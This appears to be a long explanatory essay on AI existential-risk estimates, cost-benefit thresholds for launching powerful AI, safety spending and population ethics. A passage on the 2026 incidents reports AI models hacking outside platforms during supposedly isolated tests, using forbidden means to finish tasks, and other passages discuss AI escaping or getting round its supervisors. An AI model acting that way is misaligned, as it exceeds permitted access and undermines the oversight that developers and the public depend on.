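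| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 2030 | No new safeguards | 21.5% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Everyone dies | 2036 | None | Over 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Everyone dies | No date | None | About 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | Irreversible AI takeover | Within an 18-month period | Full speed | 75% (example) |

Averaging the last column would be meaningless, because the rows describe different events. The 21.5 percent and the 2 percent could both be right.

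### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during a test in an environment that should have been isolated. Maxwell reports that Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged hacks by their own systems. These incidents are a reason to raise any low estimate of catastrophic risk that depended on AI doing only what its developers want.

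How much everyone else should change their estimate depends on how much likelier such incidents are in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds of catastrophe by that ratio. If, for illustration, the incidents are twice as likely in the world heading for catastrophe, an estimate of 5 percent should rise to about 10 percent, and an estimate of 50 percent to about 67 percent. If they are equally likely in both worlds, neither estimate should change.

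Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to break out of human control, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect unreliable systems to fail early, when the damage is still small. The incidents fit both views, so they may favor one over the other less strongly than the headlines suggested.

The incidents also don't show whether the later steps to extinction would happen. A model that hacks a company during a test may be using forbidden means to complete its assigned task, without any lasting aim of its own. To cause extinction, a more capable model would have to overcome people who were trying to stop it, and developers might learn from these failures how to prevent worse ones. In its August safety report, Anthropic still considered catastrophic harm from AI that does research and development on its own to be a low risk, but was less confident than before.

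In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Franzen (2026) argues that an AI capable of destroying humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could defend themselves with other powerful AI systems. The first argument is weak, because intelligent people can be indifferent to others, and an AI's aims need not improve with its abilities. The second is better, but it works only if developers can control the defending systems. Franzen worries more about people who use AI to harm others.

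### Whether policy should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of AI's existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can base a probability on similar past cases, or on a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroid impacts. Neither exists for extinction from AI, so forecasters must rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

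Forecasters can't easily establish a good track record on rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance, and another gives each a 0.1 percent chance. Even if the first forecaster is right, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case the second will look more accurate. If a forecaster correctly predicted human extinction, no one would be left to confirm it.

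The software engineer Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, similarly complains that most people who hear "10 percent" from Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, will assume the number comes from data or a tested model. Gold thinks researchers should explain what could go wrong and leave out the number. His other objection, that Hubinger only graduated in 2019, is weaker because nobody has experience with superintelligence.

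When a warning mentions only "a serious risk", a reader can't tell whether that means one in ten or one in ten thousand. Numerical estimates show where people disagree, provided people also state what event they are estimating, by what date, and under what condition.

People who want governments to act despite the uncertainty reply that treating the risk as zero is also an estimate, with no better evidence behind it. Even if superintelligence would prevent every death, a government that rejects a one-year delay in order to save lives implicitly assumes that the delay would lower the chance of extinction by less than about 0.75 percentage points.

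This is a good reply to anyone who thinks doing nothing is neutral, but it doesn't show that 10 percent is a better estimate than 1 percent. A government might also reject the delay for other reasons, such as the loss of freedom that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about. They still want governments to act, by building up society's resilience.

The reply would also justify too much if it applied to any probability, however small. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 8,200 expected deaths, and people can invent any number of one-in-a-million dangers. Somebody has to judge which dangers are credible, and the incidents of 2026 make the danger from AI more credible.

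Irving says his 50 percent estimate isn't precise and reflects several fundamental disagreements about AI that researchers can't expect to settle until it is too late to change course. That is a good reason to decide before the evidence is complete, but an unsettled question doesn't imply even odds. For example, nobody knows whether there is life on Jupiter's moon Europa, and someone who puts the chance at 5 percent is as entitled to that view as someone who puts it at 50.

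How much the exact risk matters depends on the decision. Assuming AI would prevent every death, a year's delay is justified only if it removes about 15 percent of the risk when the risk is 5 percent, but only 1.5 percent of it when the risk is 50 percent. If the risk is 0.1 percent, even removing all of it would not justify the delay. A government deciding whether to delay for a year therefore gains far more from learning whether the risk is 0.1 percent or 5 percent than from learning whether it is 20 percent or 75 percent.

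Some measures make sense across most of that range. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports preparatory steps despite substantial uncertainty, partly because a public backlash against AI could otherwise lead to badly reasoned rules, such as broad bans on new data centres. Lifland accepts that officials deciding whether to block a model will have to make contested judgements, because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but still prefers that to letting companies weigh risks to the public against their own activities.

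### The same untested machine

Trials have measured only AI's smaller benefits, such as the extra cancers that Swedish radiologists found on mammograms with AI's help. A general cure for ageing is as much a forecast as extinction is, so it would be a mistake to treat the mammogram results as evidence for the cure while dismissing extinction as speculation.

The economist Charles Jones is probably right to suspect that the large benefits and the large risks go together. An AI that can run thousands of experiments and invent new medicines without supervision would probably also be better at designing weapons and getting round the people who supervise it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives some support for this. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes how the panel considered benefits in June and July 2026,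 a month after the forecasts about risk, under the same slow and rapid scenarios.

| Experts' median forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2 percent | 10 percent |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

These beliefs about two imagined worlds show that the same experts expect both more medical progress and more danger from more capable AI, but they don't prove that faster AI would cause either. The experts also expect far less medical progress than AI's strongest supporters do. Even with rapid AI progress, their figure for 2100 is well short of the 150-year lifespan Amodei thinks possible within about a decade of powerful AI. Many doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much about the three diseases in the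 near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high.

Catastrophe and medical cures from AI both depend on AI becoming powerful, so doubting that it will makes both less likely without changing their relative likelihood. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that AI becomes powerful enough to transform medicine, and that if it does, there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and an 80 percent chance of the cures (all invented figures). Overall, catastrophe then has an 8 percent chance and the cures 32 percent. If a sceptic lowers the 40 percent to 10, those chances fall to 2 percent and 8 percent, and the cures are still four times as likely.

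The ratio changes only if people disagree about something else, mainly whether developers can control a very capable AI. Better control would make catastrophe less likely and leave more people alive to receive the cures. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who wants the United States and China to pause together, told Semafor that anyone who wants to benefit from AI's growth and abundance needs "to avoid the risks involved". Narrow systems could also weaken the link between AI's benefits and its risks, to the extent that they provide the same medicine without the same dangers.

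Someone who expects AI to stay close to its present abilities has little reason to fear extinction from it, but also little medical reason to oppose a slowdown, since the next models would add little to what medicine can already do with AI.

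## How much risk a given gain can justify

People who agree on the chance of catastrophe can still disagree about whether to go ahead with AI, because they value its benefits differently. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones compares AI's gains with its danger, starting from the price people put on their own safety. In an invented example, workers want an extra $1,000 a year to do a job with a one-in-10,000 annual chance of death. Across 10,000 such workers, the extra pay comes to $10 million for one expected death.

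American regulators value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 for each year of life. Jones puts the average American's consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption.

### When to stop

Suppose AI raises everyone's income by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, and suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. Using AI for one more year makes consumption 10 percent higher in every later year. It also brings a 1 percent chance of losing all those years, which is an expected loss equal to 6 percent of each year's consumption. The gain is larger, so people should keep using AI.

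More generally, let g be the growth rate AI brings, δ the yearly chance of extinction and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g, which means v < g/δ.

The size of the population and the weight people give to the future cancel out, because they multiply both sides.

In this example g/δ is 10, so people should stop when v reaches 10. As people get richer, v rises because an extra dollar matters less to them while their lives matter just as much. How fast v rises depends on gamma, which here measures how quickly extra income loses its value. (Bostrom's gamma of 0.26 concerns extra years of life.) With a gamma of 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, while with a gamma of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

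If c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, the formulas are:

- gamma of 1: v = 6 + ln c
- gamma of 2: v = 7c − 1

Both give a v of 6 for today's average American. For v to reach 10, consumption has to rise 55-fold in the first case but only 57 percent in the second.

| Gamma | Yearly risk | Rise in income before stopping | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
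| 1 | 1 percent | 55-fold | 40 | 33 percent |
| 2 | 1 percent | 57 percent | 4.5 | 4 percent |
| 3 | 1 percent | 27 percent | 2.4 | 2 percent |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2 percent | None | 0 | 0 |

(The years measure how intensively people use AI. Jones simplifies by treating all the growth and all the danger as arriving at once.)

A person with a gamma of 1 would accept up to a one-in-three chance of ending humanity to become 55 times richer, which is about the gap between Americans and people in the poorest countries today. A person with a gamma of 2 would accept at most a 4 percent chance for the same gain.

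At a yearly risk of 2 percent, g/δ is 5. A year of life is worth more than that, so everyone in the table stops at once. They do so at any yearly risk above about 1.7 percent, whatever the value of gamma. Jones says the 1 and 2 percent figures are "completely made up", and no forecaster could tell such risks apart. The AI Futures Project offers, as an example, a limit of 1 percent a month, or about 11 percent a year. By this rule, incomes would have to grow by 68 percent a year to justify that risk.

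### Which gamma

Jones finds the results for a gamma of 1 or less unappealing. If AI made everyone infinitely rich, a person with such a gamma would accept any risk short of certain extinction. With a gamma of 1, the results are odd even under ordinary growth, because lowering AI's yearly risk would lead people to accept a higher total risk. If the yearly risk were 0.5 percent, according to the formula, they would use AI for the equivalent of 140 years and accept a total risk of 50 percent.

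Economists don't agree on the right value of gamma. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, prefer a value above 1, which they say fits most estimates of how cautious individuals are. But Danial Lashkari points out in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that gamma also affects how much more people will pay for safety if they are richer. Studies of that relationship imply a gamma between about 0.3 and 0.8.

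Taken literally, a gamma in that range means that the value of a year of life would never rise faster than income. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, there would then be no point at which to stop, and extinction would become practically certain. That seems a better reason to distrust the extrapolation than to accept extinction. The studies concern small risks to individuals with ordinary incomes, so they are weak evidence of how someone 55 times richer would feel about the end of humanity.

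Growiec and Prettner also question these models' use of a single number for both how people spread their spending over time and how willing they are to risk human extinction. There is no obvious reason why the two should match.

The figures here come from the November 2023 working paper, whose final version appeared in a journal as Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*. Jones's August 2025 slides for a talk on *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* summarize the article's results. They repeat the 33 percent for a gamma of 1, but give "2% or less" for gammas of 2 and 3 together. That matches the working paper only for a gamma of 3, since the paper gives 4 percent for a gamma of 2. The difference between 2 and 4 percent matters little compared with the gap between either and 33 percent.

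### Longer lives

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk of extinction when AI is launched. Without AI, incomes grow by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, incomes grow by 10 percent a year or become infinite at once. AI may also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200 years.

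The acceptable-risk threshold is the chance of extinction at which launching and not launching are equally good.

| What AI brings | Gamma just above 1 | Gamma of 2 | Gamma of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite income | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 percent growth, death rate halved | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite income, death rate halved | 95% | 30% | 27% |

At a gamma of 2, infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than 10 percent growth does, because well-being then has a ceiling and the average American is already six-sevenths of the way to it. In the slides, Jones observes that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, but people do need more years to enjoy what they have.

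The value of extra income levels off as people get richer, which limits how much risk of death it can justify. Longer life has no such ceiling, and it can be weighed directly against extinction risk, because a person who dies of cancer and a person whom AI kills both lose the rest of their lives. If AI lowered the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent but added a yearly extinction risk of 0.5 percent, each person's chance of surviving the year would stay the same.

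In Jones's formula, nearly all of the 29 percent threshold at a gamma of 2 comes from medicine. If AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2 percent, the threshold would still be about 26 percent.

The threshold depends heavily on how much of the medical gain requires the dangerous AI. If narrow systems would halve the death rate anyway, launching the dangerous AI would add only income, and the threshold would fall from 29 percent to about 4 percent. A smaller medical gain also lowers it. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected Americans in 2100 to live ten years longer with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. In Jones's model, raising life expectancy from 100 to 110, along with 10 percent growth, gives a threshold of about 9 percent. Bostrom's 1,400 extra years would give about 50 percent in the same model. That is far below Bostrom's own 97 percent, largely because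 Jones gives distant years less weight.

### Giving the future more weight

Jones finds that people who care more about the future should accept less risk of extinction, since they have more to lose, but only if AI does not lengthen lives. His main case discounts the future by 1 percent a year, after allowing for births. Lowering that rate to −0.45 percent reduces the highest acceptable extinction risk for infinite income from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent, at a gamma of 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the highest acceptable risk from 30 percent to 91 percent.

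In this model, births stay proportional to the population, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. When future years count almost as much as present ones, the people added by that growth make up nearly all the value of launching.

Jones argues that this does not depend on endless population growth, and gives a simpler case. Suppose the same number of people are born every year and each lives for a fixed time. If AI doubled that time, twice as many people would be alive at any moment. Someone who cared about the total and did not discount the future would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction in return.

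The reply shows that the surprising result does not need endless growth, but the size of the number depends on it. Both versions also assume that a longer life for a future person can make up for a risk to everyone now alive, an assumption many people would reject.

### A poorer person

According to SIEPR, Jones suggests that poor countries may accept more risk than rich ones, because a given rise in income matters more to people who have little. He gives no figure for poorer people, but one can be calculated from his formula.

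A person with a gamma of 2 who consumes a fifth as much as the average American, or about $8,000 a year, values a year of life (v) at 7 × 0.2 − 1, or 0.4 years' consumption. With 10 percent growth and a yearly risk of 1 percent, this person would also stop when v reached 10, at 1.57 times today's American average. Getting there would take nearly 21 years of growth, compared with 4.5 for the average American, so the total risk would be about 19 percent instead of 4 percent.

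The disagreement is sharper at a yearly risk of 2 percent. The average American would stop at once, while the poorer person would continue for almost 15 years and accept a 25 percent chance of extinction. Someone with twice the average American's consumption would refuse to start even at 1 percent. All three would face the same risk, so no single decision could suit them all.

The direction of this result is plausible, but the 19 percent is not reliable. A year of life includes everything a person consumes in that year, so it ought to be worth at least one year's consumption. Jones makes this point in a note and credits it to the economist Sherwin Rosen. In the formula, v falls below 1 for anyone who consumes less than about $11,400 a year, two-sevenths of the American average. The person in the example consumes less than that. At $11,400, the accepted risk is about 16 percent.

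When consumption is below one-seventh of the American level, about $5,700 a year or $16 a day, v is negative, and the formula treats life as worse than death and extinction as a benefit. This is a defect of the formula, which Jones fitted to Americans, not evidence of how poor people value their lives. The calculation therefore fails for everyone below the extreme-poverty line of $3 a day, and for many people well above it, so it cannot support a claim that the world's poorest would welcome the gamble.

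With a gamma of 1, the formula gives more plausible results at low incomes. The person on $8,000 a year would accept a risk of about 43 percent, compared with 33 percent for the average American. The gap between rich and poor is then much smaller, so even the claim that poor people should accept far more risk depends on gamma.

### Who gets the benefits, and who decides

In Jones's models, everyone's income grows at the same rate and everyone's life lengthens by the same amount. The extinction risk would be shared equally, but the benefits might not be. At a gamma of 2, a person whose income grew by 10 percent a year but who couldn't get the new medicine should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent, not 29 percent. If that person's income grew by only 3 percent a year, the threshold would be about 1.5 percent, and for someone who gained nothing it would be zero.

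The people who decide may also be unusually willing to take risks. Jones suggests this may be true of the entrepreneurs building AI. Growiec and Prettner argue that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the choice for everyone and that, judging by their careers, these people have exceptionally little fear of existential risk. Competition might push even a cautious leader into the gamble. Some developers might therefore accept a risk of 33 percent, but that threshold could be a very poor guide to the risk they should impose on others.

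### One death in ten, or a one-in-ten chance of all

Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. He acknowledges that many people feel the two are different, and that accounting for this difference could lower the thresholds.

Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary reason for the feeling. When individuals take separate risks, some survive and have children, but a risk that everyone takes together could leave no survivors. Natural selection should therefore favour more caution about shared risks. That may explain why people object to the comparison, but it doesn't settle whether they are right to. Growiec and Prettner allow for the extra caution by trying several discount rates. This is a blunt method, because discounting reduces the value of the future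 whether or not AI threatens it.

Discounting also has the awkward consequence that enough early wealth can outweigh even certain extinction later. Growiec and Prettner describe an AI that serves people well for years and then kills them, perhaps because it discovers a new technology or because rapid growth slowly makes the planet uninhabitable. In their preferred case, with a gamma above 1, they still find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might not develop such AI at all if the risk could not be eliminated.

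Another problem is what to do when nobody knows the risk. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction is equally likely to be 1 percent or 2 percent. Someone who averages the two gets 1.5 percent, which is below the dividing line of 1.7 percent, and goes ahead. Lashkari asks whether people should instead plan for the worst plausible figure. Anyone who did so here would stop at once, because 2 percent is above the line, even if they agreed with the first person about the evidence, the benefits and the value of life.

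Jones's thresholds, like Bostrom's threshold for a now-or-never choice, don't account for the option of making AI safer before launching it. Jones notes that the best choice may be to wait until nobody can lower the risk further before applying the calculation. So even if the threshold is 29 percent, a 28 percent risk doesn't justify launching if another year of work would lower it to 20 percent.

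### How much to spend on safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the paper the slides are based on, begins with COVID-19. Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's GDP to limit a disease that, by Jones's rough figure, killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous.

He then applies the value of $10 million per life, which makes avoiding a 1 percent chance of death worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger will arrive within 20 years, that could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP every year until then, provided the money removed the whole risk.

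In practice, some of the risk may be impossible to remove, and safety work may be inefficient. In Jones's main example:

- The chance of extinction is 1 percent, and it arrives in ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of it.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that half, lowering the risk from 1 percent to 0.75.
- Future generations count for nothing.

In the model, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Optimal spending falls to 5.9 percent of GDP if only a fifth of the risk can be removed, and rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one.

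Because all these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. The average answer was 8.1 percent of GDP, and in 65 percent of the runs it was at least 1 percent. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) puts 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year, and quotes Jones saying the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

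The recommendation in the main example is hard to reconcile with its inputs. Spending a year's GDP costs about $86,000 per person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 per person at $10 million per life. Yet the recommended spending of 15.8 percent of GDP a year adds up to more than a year and a half's GDP.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in single years of consumption but measures spending in ten-year periods, which makes safety spending look ten times as cost-effective as it is. If both are measured in years and nothing else changes, no spending is justified until the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the median answer from AI researchers in 2023, the right amount to spend is about 8 percent of GDP a year.

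So spending on that scale is justified only if the risk is several percent or safety work is more effective than Jones assumes. A smaller budget is much easier to defend. In the slides, Jones suggests $100 billion, which is about a third of 1 percent of GDP, or roughly $300 per American. That would be worth the cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, even if only American lives count. This is a modest requirement, since the first few safety projects are probably the best ones.

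Lashkari doubts that anyone knows what the larger sums would buy. During the pandemic, people could see the deaths and the cost of staying at home, while the danger from AI is more speculative and the remedies are less clear. For comparison, he puts American spending on climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP and all investment in AI at about 1 percent. He notes that most proposals for making AI safer would also affect its development, so a government can't choose the safety budget and the speed of development separately.

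Companies have little reason to spend such sums on their own. Jones told Gilson that each laboratory joins the race because it thinks that the danger will exist whether or not it slows down and that it may be more careful than its rivals. He suggests taxing the specialised chips that AI runs on and spending the revenue on safety research. The slides also raise the possibility of concentrating on narrow AI for medical research, which would keep the benefit that justifies most of the risk in his model.

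### Slow adoption

Jones's thresholds apply to a single decision about whether to launch. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider a technology that industries can adopt one at a time while people learn how dangerous it is.

In their model, the new technology makes output grow faster, but it may turn out to have very harmful uses. They call this discovery a disaster, which could mean disinformation that damages democracy, for example, or mass unemployment. When a disaster happens, some industries can't go back to the old technology, so they keep suffering the harm. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one.

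An industry should switch to AI when this year's gain in output exceeds the expected loss. That loss depends on the chance of a disaster this year, the chance that the industry couldn't switch back, and the harm that would follow. The industries where a disaster would do the least harm should therefore switch first.

Acemoglu and Lensman work through an example in which the chance of a disaster is 20 percent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the industries using the technology are then stuck with it. The harm is between one and five times what the industry produces. Output grows by 2 percent a year with the old technology and by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent with the new one. Their formula gives these results, as long as no disaster has happened:

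| Years passed | Chance a disaster is still to come | Share of industries that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Same, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Adoption starts very slowly and then speeds up. It is complete after a little over 40 years with the slower-growing technology and after almost 60 with the faster one.

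Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly, but only if the harm from a disaster would be large. They assume that a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong, so faster growth also means faster-growing damage. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so permanent harm does far more damage than a few years' delay. If a disaster would destroy less than the industry produces, a faster-growing technology should spread sooner.

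This is a serious argument against using large benefits to justify hurrying, but it applies only partly to medicine and extinction. The model measures output, so it leaves out patients who die during the 40 years. Jones's results suggest that this omission matters, since longer life justifies far more risk than higher income does. But nobody could switch back after extinction, and the harm would be much greater than five times an industry's output. Both differences would call for even slower adoption.

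The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how few industries use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people more or increase the danger. If people learn mainly by using AI, a few careful trials are better than waiting. Keeping AI out of most industries gives little protection if a single escaped system can do the damage.

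Without regulation, companies in this model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. A tax that differed by industry could correct this exactly, but governments would need to know the likely harm in each industry. Acemoglu and Lensman also propose a simpler rule, which would ban the technology from the most dangerous industries until the chance of disaster had fallen far enough and let the others use it freely. Under this rule, a hospital could adopt a program that reads scans decades before an electricity company could let AI run the power grid.

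## Whether people not yet born count

Most of the calculations so far count only people now alive. Human extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who might have lived later, and some philosophers think this loss would be far greater than the 8.2 billion deaths.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills them all. He expects most people to think the greatest difference is between peace and the first war. With today's population, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people and the second only 82 million more. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater", because the survivors of the first could rebuild. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years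 old.

Parfit expects two very different groups to agree that extinction would be uniquely bad. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total amount of happiness, would regret the lost happiness. Others care little about that total but would regret the loss of science, art and progress towards a just world, since the greatest achievements in all three probably lie ahead. So a person can think extinction uniquely bad without believing that more happy people make the world better.

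### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many possible lives are lost for each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. The supercluster has roughly 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, the loss would be more than 10 trillion lives a second. If computers can run human minds, the loss is about 10^29 lives a second.

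Bostrom concludes from this that raising the chance of a good future matters more than reaching it sooner. Suppose a good future would last a billion years, with every year worth the same. Raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth 1 percent of those years, or 10 million, so a delay would have to last about that long to cancel the gain. Bostrom says "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for billions of years.

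The same cut is worth far less to people now alive. One percent of 8.2 billion is 82 million expected lives. If AI would prevent all 62 million deaths a year, delaying it by about 16 months would lose that many lives. The 2003 paper grants that someone who counts only existing people must balance the risk of their dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. Bostrom's 2026 timing model does this.

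Economists often discount the far future, giving effects less weight the later they occur. Parfit thinks distance in time matters no more than distance in space. He objects that at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

Counting later generations can also strengthen the case for new technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that the benefits of science grow with the period considered, if they last and exceed the added danger. Jones similarly found that giving the future more weight can justify a riskier launch if AI lengthens lives. But his model compares launching AI with never launching it, whereas in Bostrom's argument a delay only postpones the benefits and so loses little.

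### People who owe their existence to the choice

On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so the trillions who are never born lose nothing.

The main difficulty is the non-identity problem. In *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984), an extract from the same book, Parfit imagines a community that decides to use up its natural resources. People live slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. But the decision affects who marries whom and when they have children, so after a century or two, nobody alive would have been born if the community had conserved its resources. Parfit asks how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. The later people have poor lives that are still worth living, and their only alternative was never to exist. The decision is therefore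 worse for no one, yet it seems plainly wrong.

Any major decision about AI would change who is born later. Suppose a hasty launch led to a world in 2200 where AI systems kept people in dull, powerless but tolerable lives. This would be an existential catastrophe even though people survived. Yet a strict person-affecting view implies that those people would have no complaint about the launch, because they would not have existed without it, and that is hard to accept.

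As a partial solution, Parfit suggests that if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would otherwise have lived. This principle explains what is wrong with the wasteful community's choice, but it doesn't apply to extinction, where the numbers differ. Someone can therefore care a great deal about how well future people live without thinking it would be a loss if there were none.

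People who simply add up happiness face another problem, which Parfit calls the Repugnant Conclusion. They must prefer an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living to a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit looked for a theory that avoided both problems but admitted he had not found one.

### If later centuries are dangerous too

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count in full, but he thinks Bostrom's calculations are wrong because surviving this century doesn't guarantee a billion years. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a model in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20 percent, people who get through this century can expect five centuries in all, counting this one. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth 1 percent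 of five centuries, or five years.

The table extends this to safer futures.

| Risk in each later century | Average future if humanity survives this one | Value of a one-point cut this century |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 500 years | 5 years |
| 1 percent | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 0.1 percent | 100,000 years | 1,000 years |
| One in a million | 100 million years | 1 million years |

If later centuries are as dangerous as this one, eliminating this century's risk adds only one century to humanity's expected survival. People who expect high risk in every century therefore have less reason to make great sacrifices to reduce it now, though most of them assume the opposite.

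Thorstad's model removes the astronomical number, but the five years in the top row still leave a fair case for caution. A delay loses at most as many good years as it lasts, so a one-point cut in risk could justify a delay of about five years.

Bostrom's supporters can restore the astronomical number only if they assume what Thorstad calls the time of perils, a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. If two centuries with a 20 percent extinction risk each are followed by a risk of 0.01 percent a century, cutting this century's risk from 20 percent to 18 is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. Similarly, someone with a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend should try hard to stay alive, but someone who faces that chance every day for a year has more reason to enjoy the time left, because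 they will almost certainly die before the year ends.

Thorstad doubts that lasting safety is coming, since new technology created today's dangers and more new technology will follow. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend enough on safety to bring the risk down. Thorstad replies that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that pushes asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

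He leaves aside the argument that matters most here: AI itself might end the dangerous period by giving one entity the power to manage every other risk. If superintelligence will either kill everyone or make later centuries very safe, the bottom row of the table is closer to the truth than the top one. However, people also fear that AI could give a single entity permanent control.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the same reasoning to a later claim of Bostrom's. If Earth held a billion people for a billion years, there would be 10^16 future lives, and cutting the risk by one millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million of them on average. But for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk in every century would have to be below about two in a million, which no single generation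 can arrange. A critical reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, illustrates the point with a risk of 0.001 percent every thousand years, which leaves only a 0.0045 percent chance of surviving a billion years.

Bostrom's side can still appeal to uncertainty about future risk. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that each later century will carry a 20 percent risk of extinction, and sees a 1 percent chance that the risk will be one in a million. Averaged over both possibilities, cutting the risk now by one percentage point adds about 10,000 years of human survival, nearly all of it from the unlikely case in which later centuries are safe. Anyone who averages this way can accept Bostrom's argument without believing in the time of perils, as long as they can't rule it out.

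### How many people there will be

Thorstad also objects that Bostrom and others count how many people a planet or galaxy could hold, whereas demographers try to predict how many will be born. The average woman now has about 2.3 children, down from more than five in 1965. Demographers expect the population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then to fall. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born.

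That is a tiny fraction of 10^16, but it is around three times the number of people now alive, enough to change some decisions. If AI would prevent every death, the hypothetical ten-year pause loses lives on balance, but it breaks even once about 4.2 billion future people are counted.

The projection also assumes that human life stays much as it is now. It has little bearing on a world in which AI has cured ageing or raises children, and none on digital minds, which someone could program to multiply. Thorstad notes that people who value such minds might have to put the minds' safety ahead of humans'.

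### Tiny chances of vast gains

If each star in the supercluster supported 10 billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once. An action with a one-in-100-trillion chance of securing those lives would have the same expected value as saving a billion people for certain. People could claim a chance that small for almost any scheme, so anyone maximizing expected value would have to neglect the sick and the poor in favor of whichever scheme had the largest possible future population, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

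One remedy is to ignore very small probabilities, but many small contributions can add up to a large reduction in risk. If a million people together could lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, each would lower it by an average of one in a hundred million. If they all ignored probabilities that small, none of them would act.

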